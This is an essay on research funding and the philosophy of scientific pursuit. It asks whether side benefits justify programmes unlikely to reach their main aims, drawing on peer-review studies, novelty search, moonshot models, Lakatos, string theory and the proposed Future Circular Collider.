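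There is also some evidence that ordering unusual equipment brings larger side benefits. Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues studied companies that became suppliers to CERN, and found that orders were associated with more research and better economic performance afterwards. The association came mainly from high-tech orders, and was weaker or not statistically significant for others. People can tell beforehand whether an order is for cables from a catalogue or for a magnet nobody has built before, so they could use this difference to predict side benefits. But the finding is a correlation, and much of the gain is commercial.

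Yaqub and colleagues reviewed 1,000 pairs of grants and papers on topics close to HIV and 1,000 on more distant topics. Only a quarter of the close spillovers and a third of the distant ones seemed unexpected from the grant's description. This suggests that many spillovers are foreseeable, but it's much easier to see how a grant led to an existing paper than to predict the paper. A sample of published papers also leaves out spillovers that people expected but that never happened.

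The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* says that less is known about why research moves into other areas than about how often it does. Without knowing the reasons, a funder can't be confident that a pattern in old grants will hold for a new kind of programme. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) mentions an argument that the more fundamental the research, the less certain it is which technologies will come out of it. If that is true of other by-products, they will be hardest to predict in the fields where scientists most often appeal to them.

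### How well reviewers predict results

Shaw's evidence suggested that reviewers' scores predict success to some extent in the short term but not beyond about five years. Azoulay and colleagues ran another test to check that funding near the cut-off was close to random. They took 8,704 funded grants ranked within 25 places of the cut-off and asked whether the better-ranked ones had produced more papers or patents.

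They found no statistically significant relationship. Ranking 25 places higher was associated with fewer than 0.2 extra papers, when the average grant produced about seven. They also cite Li and Agha (2017), who looked at all funded grants instead of just those near the cut-off and found that better scores did go with better results. The two findings are compatible, since reviewers may be able to tell an excellent application from a mediocre one but not to rank applications that are about equally good. Neither test can show what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money.

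Adjusting for differences between research areas barely changes the apparent effect of NIH funding, which falls from 2.6 patents per $10 million to 2.5. If the NIH could tell which areas would lead to more patents, and gave them more money, the effect should fall further. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the NIH may be unable to anticipate which areas have the most potential. But they also explain that its rules make it hard to direct money to a promising combination of disease and method, so NIH staff might have good hunches that they can't act on.

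Reviewers in these studies scored the quality of applications and weren't asked to forecast side benefits. A team building an excellent instrument might score low because its plan for its main question is weak. So the results don't show how reliable estimates of side benefits are, although they give little reason to trust fine distinctions.

To test such estimates directly, a funder could ask reviewers to predict what side benefits each applicant's team would produce by a certain date. On that date, people who hadn't seen the predictions would score what each team had produced. The slope of the line relating the results to the predictions would be the reliability the funder needs for shrinkage. For example, if predictions that differ by 10 points go with results that differ by 2.5 points on average, the reliability is 0.25. The funder could also choose among borderline applications by lottery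 and follow both the winners and the losers, to learn how much the teams would have produced without the grant and so which benefits were replaceable.

Some forecasts for big physics projects are specific enough to check later. In *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a big science center*, Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues (2023) projected the costs and benefits up to 2038 of a major upgrade to the Large Hadron Collider, and put the chance of a positive net value at 94%. That percentage reflects uncertainty about the numbers in their model, and it would be too high if the model were wrong. Comparing the projection with what happens by 2038 would help test the model, but even a perfect forecast for one machine wouldn't show that anyone can predict which of two programmes will produce more side benefits.

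## Choosing research for its by-products when the main aim is unlikely

A funder who could predict side benefits accurately would still have to decide how much weight to give them when choosing a programme. This decision matters most when a programme is unlikely to reach its main goal, because the case for funding it then often rests on its side benefits. When success is likely, the goal alone may justify the money.

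### Four positions

If side benefits count fully, the value of a research programme is V = pG + S − C, where p is the probability of achieving the main aim, G is the value of achieving it, S is the value of the side benefits and C is the cost. A programme can therefore be the best choice even if it has almost no chance of achieving its main aim.

A more cautious funder uses side benefits only to break ties, so applicants can't make up for a weak main aim with a long list of by-products. But exact ties are rare, and if the funder treats small differences as ties, its preferences can become circular. Suppose programmes A, B and C have a 20%, 17% and 14% chance of success, and the funder calls any difference below 4 points a tie. If C has the best side benefits and A the worst, the funder prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C.

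Duerr and Fischer say that any account of pursuit should address, among other questions, whose perspective to take. A rule that funders should count side benefits but individual researchers shouldn't seems too strict, since a student choosing a laboratory has good reason to ask what skills she will have if the project fails. Others might defend the rule because by-products often exist only when somebody is trying hard to reach the goal. The X-rays at SPEAR, for example, depended on physicists who wanted collisions and kept the beams running.

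Finally, someone might refuse to count side benefits at all, either because nobody can foresee them or because a funder who wants them should pay for them directly.

### Speculation and creative searches

Currie's hunch is that, in many contexts, the right choice of what to pursue depends on the indirect benefits rather than on what people would gain by confirming or refuting the hypothesis. He doesn't defend this hunch in the abstract, but two of his published papers offer some support for it.

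Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, defines a speculative hypothesis by its function rather than its lack of evidence. Scientists put such hypotheses forward to open up new research, help build other theories or experiments, show that something is possible, or connect separate bodies of knowledge. Suppose a group of animals disappears from the fossil record at about the time grassland replaced forest. A palaeontologist who guesses that the change killed them off has little evidence yet. But the guess connects the extinction to what ecologists know about grasslands and gives researchers a reason to find out whether the animals ate leaves or grass. They will learn something about the animals' diet even if the guess is wrong.

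One worry is that any speculation could be defended as "productive". The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that when one story about how a trait evolved as an adaptation fails, biologists usually just replace it with another. Speculation like this keeps people busy without teaching them much. Currie proposes judging each speculation by whether it serves its particular purpose. A story meant only to show that a trait could have evolved gradually doesn't need much evidence, but it must fit what people already know. A speculation that connects two bodies of knowledge needs some support of its own. Funders could reasonably apply this test to research that is unlikely to achieve its main aim, although Currie admits that scientists have far fewer explicit standards for speculation than for ordinary hypotheses.

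Currie's other argument concerns research on existential risk. *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* compares "cold" searches, which methodically try solutions close to those already expected to work, with "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. He thinks modern science rewards cold searches because peer reviewers favour work they recognise, the head of a large laboratory who gambles on an odd idea puts many junior careers at risk, and jobs are scarce. According to a *Nature* editorial he cites, only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

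Currie argues that research on existential risk needs "hotter" searches, meaning ones that explore more widely. The dangers from new technologies have no precedent, they involve systems that scientists can't isolate and study one at a time, and nobody has a complete list of them. He observes that exploring widely can sometimes matter more than finding the best spot. If so, a failed attempt can still be worth making because it shows what an unexplored area is like.

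Currie acknowledges that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. The philosopher Mike Schneider makes a related point in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020). He cites the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who complained that theoretical physicists spend too much time on arbitrary new guesses, and that the great advances came from people who took the established theories seriously. If Rovelli is right, physics has done plenty of hot searching and gained little from it. Schneider concludes that we don't yet understand how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science.

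Currie could reply that he recommends hot searches only where the situation calls for them. People studying unprecedented disasters have much less to build on than physicists, who have very successful theories. This reply seems right to me for young fields with few established results, but it gives a funder little reason to prefer long shots in other fields.

Currie also points out that a community can be creative even if its members aren't. Cautious researchers who begin from very different starting points will together explore a wide range of ideas. A funder can therefore support unusual starting points without asking anyone to risk a career on a distant idea. This somewhat supports the view that side benefits are more the funder's concern than the individual researcher's.

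### Mazes in which aiming for the exit fails

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue, more radically, that an ambitious goal can be a bad guide to the steps needed to reach it, because those steps may not look like progress. Their best-known evidence comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which they used simulated evolution to produce controllers for a robot in a maze.

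In the ordinary version, the program kept and varied the controllers that brought the robot closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. In the other version, which they called novelty search, it ignored the exit and favoured controllers that took the robot somewhere new. For each controller, the program compared the robot's final position with those of other controllers, including a stored selection of earlier ones:

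novelty = average distance to the k nearest final positions

A robot that stopped where many others had stopped scored low, and one that stopped in an empty part of the maze scored high. The program checked whether a robot had reached the exit, but only to decide when to end the search.

The harder of their two mazes had dead ends that came close to the exit but were separated from it by a wall. Robots rewarded for getting close went into these dead ends and stayed there. Rewarding closeness succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for choosing controllers at random and 39 for novelty search. Under novelty search, once many robots had ended up in the dead ends, stopping there no longer earned a high score, so the search moved on.

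This is good evidence that a misleading measure of progress can be worse than useless, but a funder should be careful about applying it to science. Lehman and Stanley could test many thousands of controllers, while a funder may be able to afford only ten programmes. The researchers also chose to measure novelty by position, which is what matters in a maze, and nobody knows the equivalent for research. Finally, the maze was enclosed. When they opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 attempts, against 2 for the ordinary method. Science resembles the open maze, because there are always more new things to study and most of them lead to little.

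Stanley and Lehman later extended the argument to human achievement in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They can reply that scientists don't chase novelty blindly, because scientists have a sense of what is interesting. This helps their case, but it means that success depends largely on the scientists' judgement, which the maze experiments don't test. Scientists can also notice that they are in a dead end and change the plan, which the robots' scoring rule didn't allow.

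The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that when a goal is distant and nobody can reliably measure progress towards it, a funder shouldn't reject a programme merely because its early results don't look like progress. The programme may be producing something that a later one needs.

### Distant questions that help later research

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Carnehl and Schneider (2022) model one way in which research can help later research. They place every possible question on a line, with similar questions close together. The answers follow a Brownian path, which wanders randomly but gradually, so knowing one answer helps people guess the answers nearby. In their example, proteins with similar sequences tend to fold into similar shapes, so each shape biologists work out helps them predict others.

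Suppose people know only the answer to the question at position 0. The uncertainty about any other question, measured as a variance, equals its distance from 0. If they also learn the answer at position X, the uncertainty about a question between the two, at position a, falls to

a(X − a) / X

This is zero at either end and largest in the middle. A new answer is therefore valuable partly because it improves guesses about everything between it and what people already knew.

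Suppose questions with known answers are worth 1 point per unit of the line, and this value falls by 1 point for each unit of variance until it reaches zero. Answering a question at a distance of 1 then adds about 0.83 points. The gain peaks at 1.5 points at a distance of 3 and drops to about 1.15 at a distance of 6, because guesses about the questions in the middle are too poor to use. Carnehl and Schneider call a question a moonshot if it lies beyond the distance that gives the largest short-term gain.

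A moonshot can still help the next researcher by making the next question both easier and more valuable. If people know the answers at 0 and 6, the question at 3 has a variance of 1.5, and answering it adds about 1.85 points. If they instead know the answers at 0 and 3, the next step outwards, to 6, has a variance of 3 and adds only 1.5 points.

It is also harder to answer in the first place. Suppose every researcher searches a range of possible answers wide enough to give an even chance of success when the variance is 3. The two routes then compare as follows:

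| | Start at 3, then try 6 | Start at 6, then try 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first researcher succeeds | 50% | 37% |
| Gain from that success | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Chance that the second then succeeds | 50% | 66% |
| Gain from the second success | 1.5 | 1.85 |

If the second researcher tries the question at 3 whenever the first one fails, the cautious route yields 1.5 points on average and the moonshot about 1.34. In the full model, however, more than two researchers choose how hard to search, so an easier and more valuable question attracts more effort. Carnehl and Schneider find that moonshots can then be worthwhile if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. This makes sense because later researchers need little help when research is cheap, and too few moonshots succeed when it is expensive.

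They also find that a funder who wants moonshots has to reward discoveries. Paying all the researchers' costs isn't enough, because a researcher with no costs would still choose the question with the highest immediate value.

The model gives a funder good reason to accept lower immediate value for the sake of later work, but weaker support for backing a programme that will probably fail. Knowledge in the model consists only of answered questions, so an unsuccessful moonshot adds no knowledge. In practice, a failed search can rule out some answers or produce a better method. A funder who wants to justify such a programme by its by-products has to add those benefits separately.

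### What a field gives its neighbours

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considered the same problem for national budgets. His paper *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) divides the criteria for funding a field into internal and external ones. The internal criteria are whether the field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are its technological, social and scientific merit. He thought the external criteria mattered more, since people inside a field are badly placed to judge whether it is worthwhile.

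In Weinberg's unusual sense of the term, the field with the most scientific merit is the one that "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighbouring scientific disciplines". Molecular biology did very well on this criterion, while high-energy physics did badly because few other scientists needed its results.

A particle physicist could fairly object to using Weinberg's criterion alone, on the grounds that finding out what matter is made of is valuable even if no chemist ever uses the answer. Weinberg didn't propose using it alone. The criterion also covers more than side benefits, since a field often helps its neighbours by achieving its main aim.

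About a decade after Weinberg gave high-energy physics a low mark, SPEAR, one of the field's machines, began supplying X-rays to researchers studying proteins. The field would have deserved a better mark if he had counted instruments as well as results, but in 1963 it would have been hard to know how much better.

### By-products that nobody can foresee

This difficulty becomes a general objection if, as Shaw argues, scientists can judge research only in retrospect because it may overturn the standards they started with. Changes elsewhere can overturn the standards too, as a passage quoted in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, a University of Turku blog essay, explains. Such changes are especially likely to affect how by-products are valued. For example, a later survey made the old Parkes recordings more valuable.

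The same doubt affects some of the models that Currie uses. In one well-known kind, researchers explore a landscape whose peaks represent important findings. Shaw objects that these models depend on a questionable assumption about the content of future research. If discoveries change what people consider important, the peaks may move during the search.

Virmajoki suggests that people should map several possible futures instead of predicting the most likely one. In his view, no programme is worth pursuing in itself, only in relation to a goal or a possible future. A funder could apply this approach to by-products. An archive of virus samples, for instance, would be useful if the virus became resistant to drugs or if a related virus started to infect people, but much less useful if the virus died out and had no dangerous relatives. The funder can compare how many plausible futures each programme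 would help with, without knowing what anyone will discover.

I think this answers Shaw for general-purpose things such as archives, instruments and skills, but not for surprises that would change the list of futures. It also still requires probabilities, because an archive that would be useful in ten very unlikely futures may not be worth building.

### Paying for the by-product directly

If the funder can foresee that the cell simulation would produce a better imaging method, it might do better to give the money to a microscopy group. This may be the most practical objection to choosing research for its by-products, because it applies even when the forecasts are good.

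The objection limits how much credit a project can get for a by-product. Suppose the imaging method would be worth 18 points to other scientists, and a microscopy group could develop it just as reliably at a cost of 4. The simulation should then get at most 4 points of credit for the method, because that is all it would save the funder. If the direct route would cost 25 points, nobody would fund the method on its own, and the simulation can get credit for the full 18.

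Together with Shaw's objection, this seems to leave side benefits with a role only in the cases where pursuing them directly is impossible or too expensive. Otherwise, the funder should pay directly for any by-product it can foresee, and it can't count those it can't foresee.

In one case, the funder can foresee the kind of benefit but not the particular benefit. People building an instrument that responds to a wide range of signals can expect it to detect something odd, but a funder can't commission that discovery in advance. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a survey of ways to pay for innovation, compares grants with patents, prizes and procurement contracts, and argues that grants are probably best for early-stage exploratory work. One reason may be that a contract has to specify what the supplier will deliver. The objector can still ask for a grant to build the instrument without pursuing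 the unlikely main aim, so the argument is strongest when that aim is the reason the instrument has to be so unusual.

Shared costs are a better reason to choose research for its by-products. SPEAR's X-rays cost little extra because the physicists had already built the ring. Someone who wanted only the X-rays in 1972 would have had to pay for a ring before knowing how many scientists would use it. Buying a dedicated source made more sense later, once demand was clear.

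Toolmakers can also use a difficult goal to judge whether their tools are good enough. The simulation team would need images of a certain sharpness and speed, and would notice if the microscope fell short. A microscopy group without a demanding user might spend years improving the wrong thing. However, another demanding user might do just as well, so this is a reason to give toolmakers a hard problem, but not necessarily this one.

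Applicants sometimes claim that talented people will join a project only if its goal is inspiring. That may be true, but it is hard to check, so a funder should ask for evidence, such as examples of people who turned down the narrower project.

### Are side benefits scientific reasons?

Some reviewers must judge a proposal only on its scientific merit. Whether they may count side benefits depends on what kind of reason a side benefit gives.

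Philosophers traditionally treat evidence as the standard example of an epistemic reason. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues for another kind, the inquisitive reason. This is a reason to work on a theory because the work will promote successful inquiry, even if the reason itself doesn't make the theory more likely to be true. He counts inquisitive reasons as epistemic partly because, like evidence, they are connected to epistemic aims and come in right and wrong kinds.

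Testability, one of Fleisher's examples, is only weak evidence for a theory, since most testable theories are false. But it is a strong reason to work on the theory, because inquiry benefits even when the test refutes it. In Currie's terms a clear refutation would be primary value, so this example doesn't show that side benefits count. Fleisher's discussion of analogies comes closer to showing that. Picturing a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls gave physicists ideas for new predictions and experiments, and a good analogy can lead to useful research even if the theory it belongs to is false.

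By this reasoning, the imaging method is an epistemic reason to run the simulation, while the income from selling microscopes is a practical one. Fleisher says that scientific experts have a special duty to follow epistemic reasons. If he is right, a reviewer judging scientific merit may consider the imaging method but should leave it to others to weigh the income.

But promoting inquiry can't be enough. Suppose a donor offers a university a telescope if its physicists will work on his favourite theory. The telescope would help inquiry, but like Sammy's sandwiches, it seems to be the wrong kind of reason to think the theory worth pursuing. The imaging method is different because the team would get it by doing the research, not as a reward for agreeing to do it.

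Whether a benefit is called epistemic matters much less to the funder, because decisions about public money have to take practical reasons into account too, and calling a benefit epistemic doesn't show that it is large.

### Portfolios and lotteries

A funder could choose most programmes by their main aims and set aside, say, a tenth of its budget for programmes that are unlikely to achieve their main aims but would produce useful by-products. If five such programmes each have an independent 10% chance of achieving their main aim, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If all five depend on the same untested imaging technique, the chance is much closer to 10%.

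The funder should look for projects that are unlikely to succeed but would fail for different reasons and produce different by-products.

Keeping the programmes different may require isolating them from one another to some extent. Currie cites the philosopher Kevin Zollman's models, in which researchers choose between two options and learn from one another's results. When each researcher can see fewer of the others' results, the group is more likely to keep exploring both options. But other people can use a programme's side benefits only if they hear about them. A sensible compromise might be to let teams choose their approaches separately and then require them to share their data and methods.

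A funder with a portfolio must still choose which unlikely programmes to include, and some funders make part of this choice by lottery. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) compares three schemes that use an element of chance to encourage novel ideas: the Explorer Grants that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants, and New Zealand's "Seed Projects". A lottery suits choosing research for its by-products in one respect, because the funder needn't claim to know which of several reasonable programmes will produce the best unexpected results. *Peer Review or Lottery?* (2019) likewise starts from the claim that judging novelty in advance is fundamentally uncertain.

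*Peer review in funding-by-lottery* (Shaw 2023) describes many lottery mechanisms, and reviewers usually still have a role in them. They might, for example, screen out bad applications before the draw. In a conference abstract, *Peer Review, Innovation, and Predicting the Future of Science*, Shaw argues that supporters of lotteries still trust peer review too much and so use lotteries too little. He would use lotteries without any such screening in luxury science, where he thinks reviewers have least to go on.

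The case for a full lottery is weaker than the case for a partial one. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* cites models in which adding some randomness works better than relying on peer review alone, but these results depend on the modellers' assumptions about reviewers. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, a blog post on research funding, concludes that peer review predicts future impact substantially better than chance, though far from perfectly. If so, a funder who ignores reviewers loses useful information, at least about main aims. Bedessem (2019) also criticises standard peer review, but suggests that decentralising the selection might be better than a lottery.

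A lottery by itself also can't make applicants bolder. If scientists have learned to propose safe projects, and still need cautious colleagues to hire them, the funder will be choosing at random among safe projects. A funder who wants long shots would have to invite them explicitly and ensure that people who try one and fail can still get their next grant.

A lottery also does not have to treat all programmes equally. The evidence from CERN's suppliers gives some reason to expect more side benefits from unusual equipment than from standard orders. A funder who finds this convincing could screen out weak or dangerous proposals, then give two tickets to each programme that would build a new kind of instrument and one to each of the others.

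## Side benefits as a defence of programmes that are not succeeding

If a funder accepts that side benefits can justify a programme that is unlikely to succeed, the people running the programme can defend it when it fails by pointing to something they learned. People learn something from nearly every programme, so a funder who always accepts this defence will almost never judge a programme a failure.

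Suppose there are 20 areas in which the cell simulation might produce a useful by-product, and that even a mediocre programme has an independent 10% chance in each. The chance that it produces at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^20 ≈ 88%

An excellent programme with a 30% chance of a by-product in each of 20 areas would almost certainly produce at least one, but a mediocre programme with a 10% chance in each would usually do so too. A team that reports a by-product afterwards has therefore given the funder hardly any evidence that its programme is excellent. The evidence is much better if the team names one area beforehand and then produces a by-product there, since an excellent programme is three times as likely to do this. The funder could also ask for results in all 20 areas, where the mediocre programme would have about two by-products and the excellent one about six.

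### What Lakatos counted as progress

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of when a programme is failing, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) and later work. He pointed out that contrary evidence alone rarely makes scientists drop a theory. The planets' elliptical orbits counted against Descartes's theory that vortices carry them around the Sun, but people rejected it only when they had Newton's theory to replace it.

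Lakatos thought of a research programme as a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*). A "protective belt" of further assumptions surrounds the core, and scientists change these assumptions when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected path, for example, astronomers can keep Newton's laws and look for an unseen body pulling on it. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict new facts and some of these predictions turn out true, and degenerating otherwise.

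Lakatos didn't think scientists should leave a programme as soon as it runs into trouble. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but astronomers couldn't detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Lakatos even allowed that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme after a rival has overtaken it. So a funder can't work out when to stop paying for a programme just from knowing that it is degenerating.

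Lakatos also valued work that misses its aim. In his dialogue about mathematics, a teacher defends a flawed proof by pointing out that Columbus didn't reach India but did find something interesting. Still, most side benefits wouldn't count as progress in Lakatos's sense. A new imaging method isn't a prediction from the simulation team's theory of infected cells, and it isn't evidence for the theory.

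It seems best to judge whether a programme is progressing towards its aim separately from whether it is worth its cost. Side benefits can help to answer only the second question. They may make a degenerating programme worth funding for a while, but they don't count as progress towards its aim.

### String theory's two aims

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings instead of points. Physicists first developed it in the late 1960s to explain the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. It had some early success before quantum chromodynamics, a theory based on quarks, replaced it (Cabrera, *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*). In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed using it to unify all the forces, including gravity. *From 𝑆-matrix theory to strings* (Van Leeuwen 2024) traces how the later theory grew out of the earlier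 one. In *Resuscitating Superstring Theory*, Schwarz calls it curious that the leading candidate for a unified theory began as an attempt to solve "a completely different problem".

The theory has not achieved its second aim either. It requires ten dimensions, and physicists suppose that six of them are rolled up too small to see. Testing it directly would take energies several orders of magnitude higher than any existing accelerator can reach. Physicists also hoped to calculate the masses and charges of particles from the theory instead of measuring them. But there may be around 10^500 ways to roll up the extra dimensions, and nobody knows which of these, if any, describes our universe. The theory's record is also poor by Lakatos's standard. Johansson and Matsubara (2009) observed in *String Theory and General Methodology* that string theorists had derived no new testable predictions despite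 decades of work.

String theory has a much better record outside its main aim. In 1991 the physicist Philip Candelas and three colleagues used it to predict how many curves of various kinds lie on a certain geometrical shape. Two mathematicians had calculated one of the numbers by other means and got a different answer, but they then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected number matched the prediction.

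Particle physics has gained too. According to the physicist Matt Strassler, string theory drew attention around 1998 to conditions in which particles behave in ways that nobody had thought to ask about and that the usual methods couldn't handle. Experimenters can look for this behaviour at the Large Hadron Collider.

These are clear side benefits, because the mathematics is correct and the methods are useful whatever the universe is made of. The philosopher Dean Rickles goes further and argues that a physical theory's success in mathematics should make people more confident that it is true. Cabrera replies that this success may be a good reason only to keep working on the theory. That seems right, since an idea can be very useful in geometry without describing any actual particle.

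### What defenders and critics disagree about

Cabrera thinks much of the quarrel over string theory comes from confusing belief in a theory with pursuit of it. The physicist Peter Woit finds it surprising that prominent theorists keep believing in string theory instead of giving it up when it can't predict anything. But they could continue to work on it without believing it. Lee Smolin, another severe critic, agrees that string theory is worth studying and mainly objects to how much attention it gets.

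Some defenders of string theory also blur the distinction between reasons to pursue a theory and reasons to believe it. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argues that a theory can gain support without any direct test, for example if physicists have searched hard for alternatives and found none. Cabrera accepts that this might be a reason to pursue string theory, but doubts that it is enough to justify believing the theory.

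Ruiz de Olano's *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?* supports the distinction with an older case. In 1960 J. J. Sakurai published a theory of the strong force. He could get almost no numerical predictions from it, because all but the roughest calculations gave infinite answers. He argued instead that it explained several unrelated puzzles in outline, such as why certain particles attract each other in one state and repel each other in another. He wrote that if it gave the right answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the odds of this being chance were 1 in 1,024.

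That figure assumes that each question was as unpredictable as a coin toss and that Sakurai hadn't picked the questions his theory could answer. He was more careful about the theory's main flaw. Its equations required the force-carrying particles to have no mass, but his explanations required them to have some. He called this perhaps the most serious objection to his theory, said he had no satisfactory answer, and published partly in the hope that someone else would find one.

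Sakurai's theory was wrong, but it showed that several forces of the same mathematical type could coexist in one theory without changing one another's strengths, which was important for the Standard Model, the present theory of known particles. As Ruiz de Olano puts it, a theory can lead to a viable one without being viable itself. This is a good argument for giving unsuccessful ideas a chance, but not an unlimited one. Sakurai was asking other physicists to explore a new idea, whereas string theory has had decades of work.

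People can also agree that the question is whether a programme is worth pursuing and still disagree about the answer. Camilleri and Ritson (2015), in *The role of heuristic appraisal in conflicting assessments of string theory*, find that the dispute is partly over what string theorists have already achieved. Defenders cite solved problems as a sign that they are on the right track, and critics deny that some of these problems have been solved. The side benefits are easier to confirm, because mathematicians can check a count of curves without taking any position on gravity.

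The critics' best argument is comparative. Ritson (2021), in *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-empirical Physics*, discusses an exchange in which Woit and the string theorist Andrew Strominger largely agree about what string theory is like but disagree about its prospects. Woit objects to pursuing string theory to the exclusion of other approaches to quantum gravity. The theory's by-products don't answer this objection, since the same physicists might have produced as much by working on something else.

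This objection also weakens the claim that string theory has no serious rivals, since a neglected approach may look unpromising only because so few people have worked on it. Cabrera replies that string theory's best-known rival, loop quantum gravity, doesn't try to unify all the forces. That is a fair reply if the goal is unification, but not if the goal is mainly a theory of gravity.

### The next collider

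In the debate over a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, physicists are already citing side benefits, though the machine has not been built. CERN's 2025 feasibility study for the Future Circular Collider put the cost of the first stage at about 15 billion Swiss francs. That December, the group drafting Europe's strategy for particle physics recommended this stage as CERN's next flagship collider.

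The first, electron-positron stage would measure the Higgs boson and other known particles far more precisely. A small mismatch with the Standard Model could reveal the influence of particles too heavy for the machine to produce. Precise data are part of the main aim, so they would have primary value even if they matched the Standard Model perfectly. But if physicists win support by promising new particles and later say the collider was for precision, they will have changed the standard for success.

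The later proton stage would search for new particles more directly. No argument guarantees a discovery this time, as the no-lose argument did for the Higgs search. But the lack of new particles since 2012 doesn't rule out a discovery at higher energies.

Fischer describes a dispute over whether naturalness gives physicists a reason to expect new particles. Naturalness is the principle that the constants of physics shouldn't need extremely fine adjustment. Supersymmetry, a family of theories in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner, would satisfy it. Supporters take this as a reason to pursue supersymmetry. Critics reply that supporters are merely using a doubtful principle and an unconfirmed theory to support each other. If a search finds no partners, theorists can often suppose that the partners are heavier, which is the kind of change Lakatos placed in the protective belt.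 A funder should therefore ask them what result would make them stop pursuing supersymmetry.

Of the main arguments for the collider, all but the search for new particles would still apply if it found nothing new:

| Argument | Kind of value | What a funder should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring known particles precisely | Main aim of the first stage | How much could the results change what physicists think? |
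| Finding new particles | Main aim of the later stage | Why expect them at these energies? |
| Training young physicists | Side benefit | Which skills could they not learn elsewhere? |
| Better magnets and detectors | Side benefit, if people learn how to build them | Could a laboratory develop them without the collider? |
| Data that can answer later questions | Side benefit | Will CERN keep the data in enough detail? |

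The argument that collider programmes should continue because they train physicists is partly circular. Losing the skills to build and run colliders would be much less serious if there were no good scientific case for another one. More general skills, such as analysing large data sets, are valuable either way, and training was the largest benefit in the LHC cost-benefit study. But young physicists could learn many of these skills in other experiments.

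Another project may be able to achieve the main aim as well. Chinese physicists have proposed a similar electron-positron collider, and if China built it first, CERN's first stage would add much less.

### A new aim, an excuse or a forecast

Once the work is over, it can be hard to tell whether a team named a side benefit in advance, honestly changed its aim, or is making an excuse for failure. If the cell simulation has failed, for example, the team might praise its microscopes in any of these cases.

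If the team is changing its aim honestly, it will admit that the simulation failed and ask the funder to decide afresh whether to fund microscopy. The new project will then have to compete with other microscopy projects. A team making an excuse wants to keep the money it got for the simulation and judges itself by a standard it chose after seeing the results. If the microscopes were a side benefit named in advance, the team will have stated in its original proposal what they were supposed to do.

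String theorists' change of aim in the 1970s looks fairly honest. Quantum chromodynamics had replaced string theory as the account of the strong force, and they had a separate reason to apply string theory to gravity, since it contained a particle with the properties expected of the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity. Few people worked on the new version until about 1984, so the change wasn't simply a way for a large community to keep its funding.

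According to IAI News' *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, conceptual progress in string theory has slowed, and its researchers now often defend it as worth pursuing instead of stressing its prospects of being correct. This more recent change is harder to judge. Cabrera would say the researchers should have defended it this way all along. But if universities hired string theorists partly because the theory seemed likely to be right, they should reconsider how many to hire now that its defenders claim less.

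### What to agree beforehand

A funder can make excuses harder by agreeing on four things with the team before the work starts:

1. Name a few side benefits, with a date for each and an outsider who will judge whether the team has delivered it. A team that names 20 has hardly committed itself to anything.
2. Count only what isn't replaceable.
3. Compare the whole programme with the best other use of the money. Showing that it is better than nothing isn't enough.
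4. Set a date for a review, and say what results would end the funding.

At the review, the funder should count only what further work would add. Suppose the first grant for the simulation cost 10 points and produced an imaging method worth 15, and the team now wants another 10 points. The chance of completing the simulation, which would be worth 100 points, has fallen to 2%, and the remaining side benefits are worth 4. The second grant is then worth

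(0.02 × 100) + 4 − 10 = −4

The first grant was good value, but the second would be a waste. The imaging method doesn't count as a benefit of the second grant, because people will keep it whether or not the programme continues. The method is some evidence that the team can deliver more, but the estimate of 4 points should already reflect that.

The fourth condition resembles a demand Lakatos attributes to the philosopher Karl Popper, that honest thinkers say in advance what would make them give up their position. Lakatos thought scientists were often right to keep a theory after an apparent refutation. The demand is easier to defend for grants, because a funder can stop paying for work on a theory without declaring the theory false, and a few people can continue the work cheaply.

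Reviews work less well for a collider because most of the money goes into building it, before there are any results. A collider review is therefore most useful before digging starts and before CERN commits to the second machine.

### Support that rises and falls

A review can end in partial support. In *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, Penn and Bauer (2025) argue that funders should adjust their support as a project develops instead of judging its worth only once. In their view, a project deserves support because it responds to new observations, to other people's models and to changes in how people use its results. They compare, for example, Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre but was still a serious scientific project, with modern geocentric pseudoscience.

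Penn and Bauer distinguish a project's viability from its promise. People assess viability by looking at how the project responds to established practices, and promise by looking at how it responds to practices they expect to become established. Penn and Bauer recommend embedding philosophers in scientific projects to make these judgements, while other philosophers continue to assess the embedded philosophers' work. That might help keep them independent, although someone who spends years with a team may still become reluctant to recommend cutting its funding.

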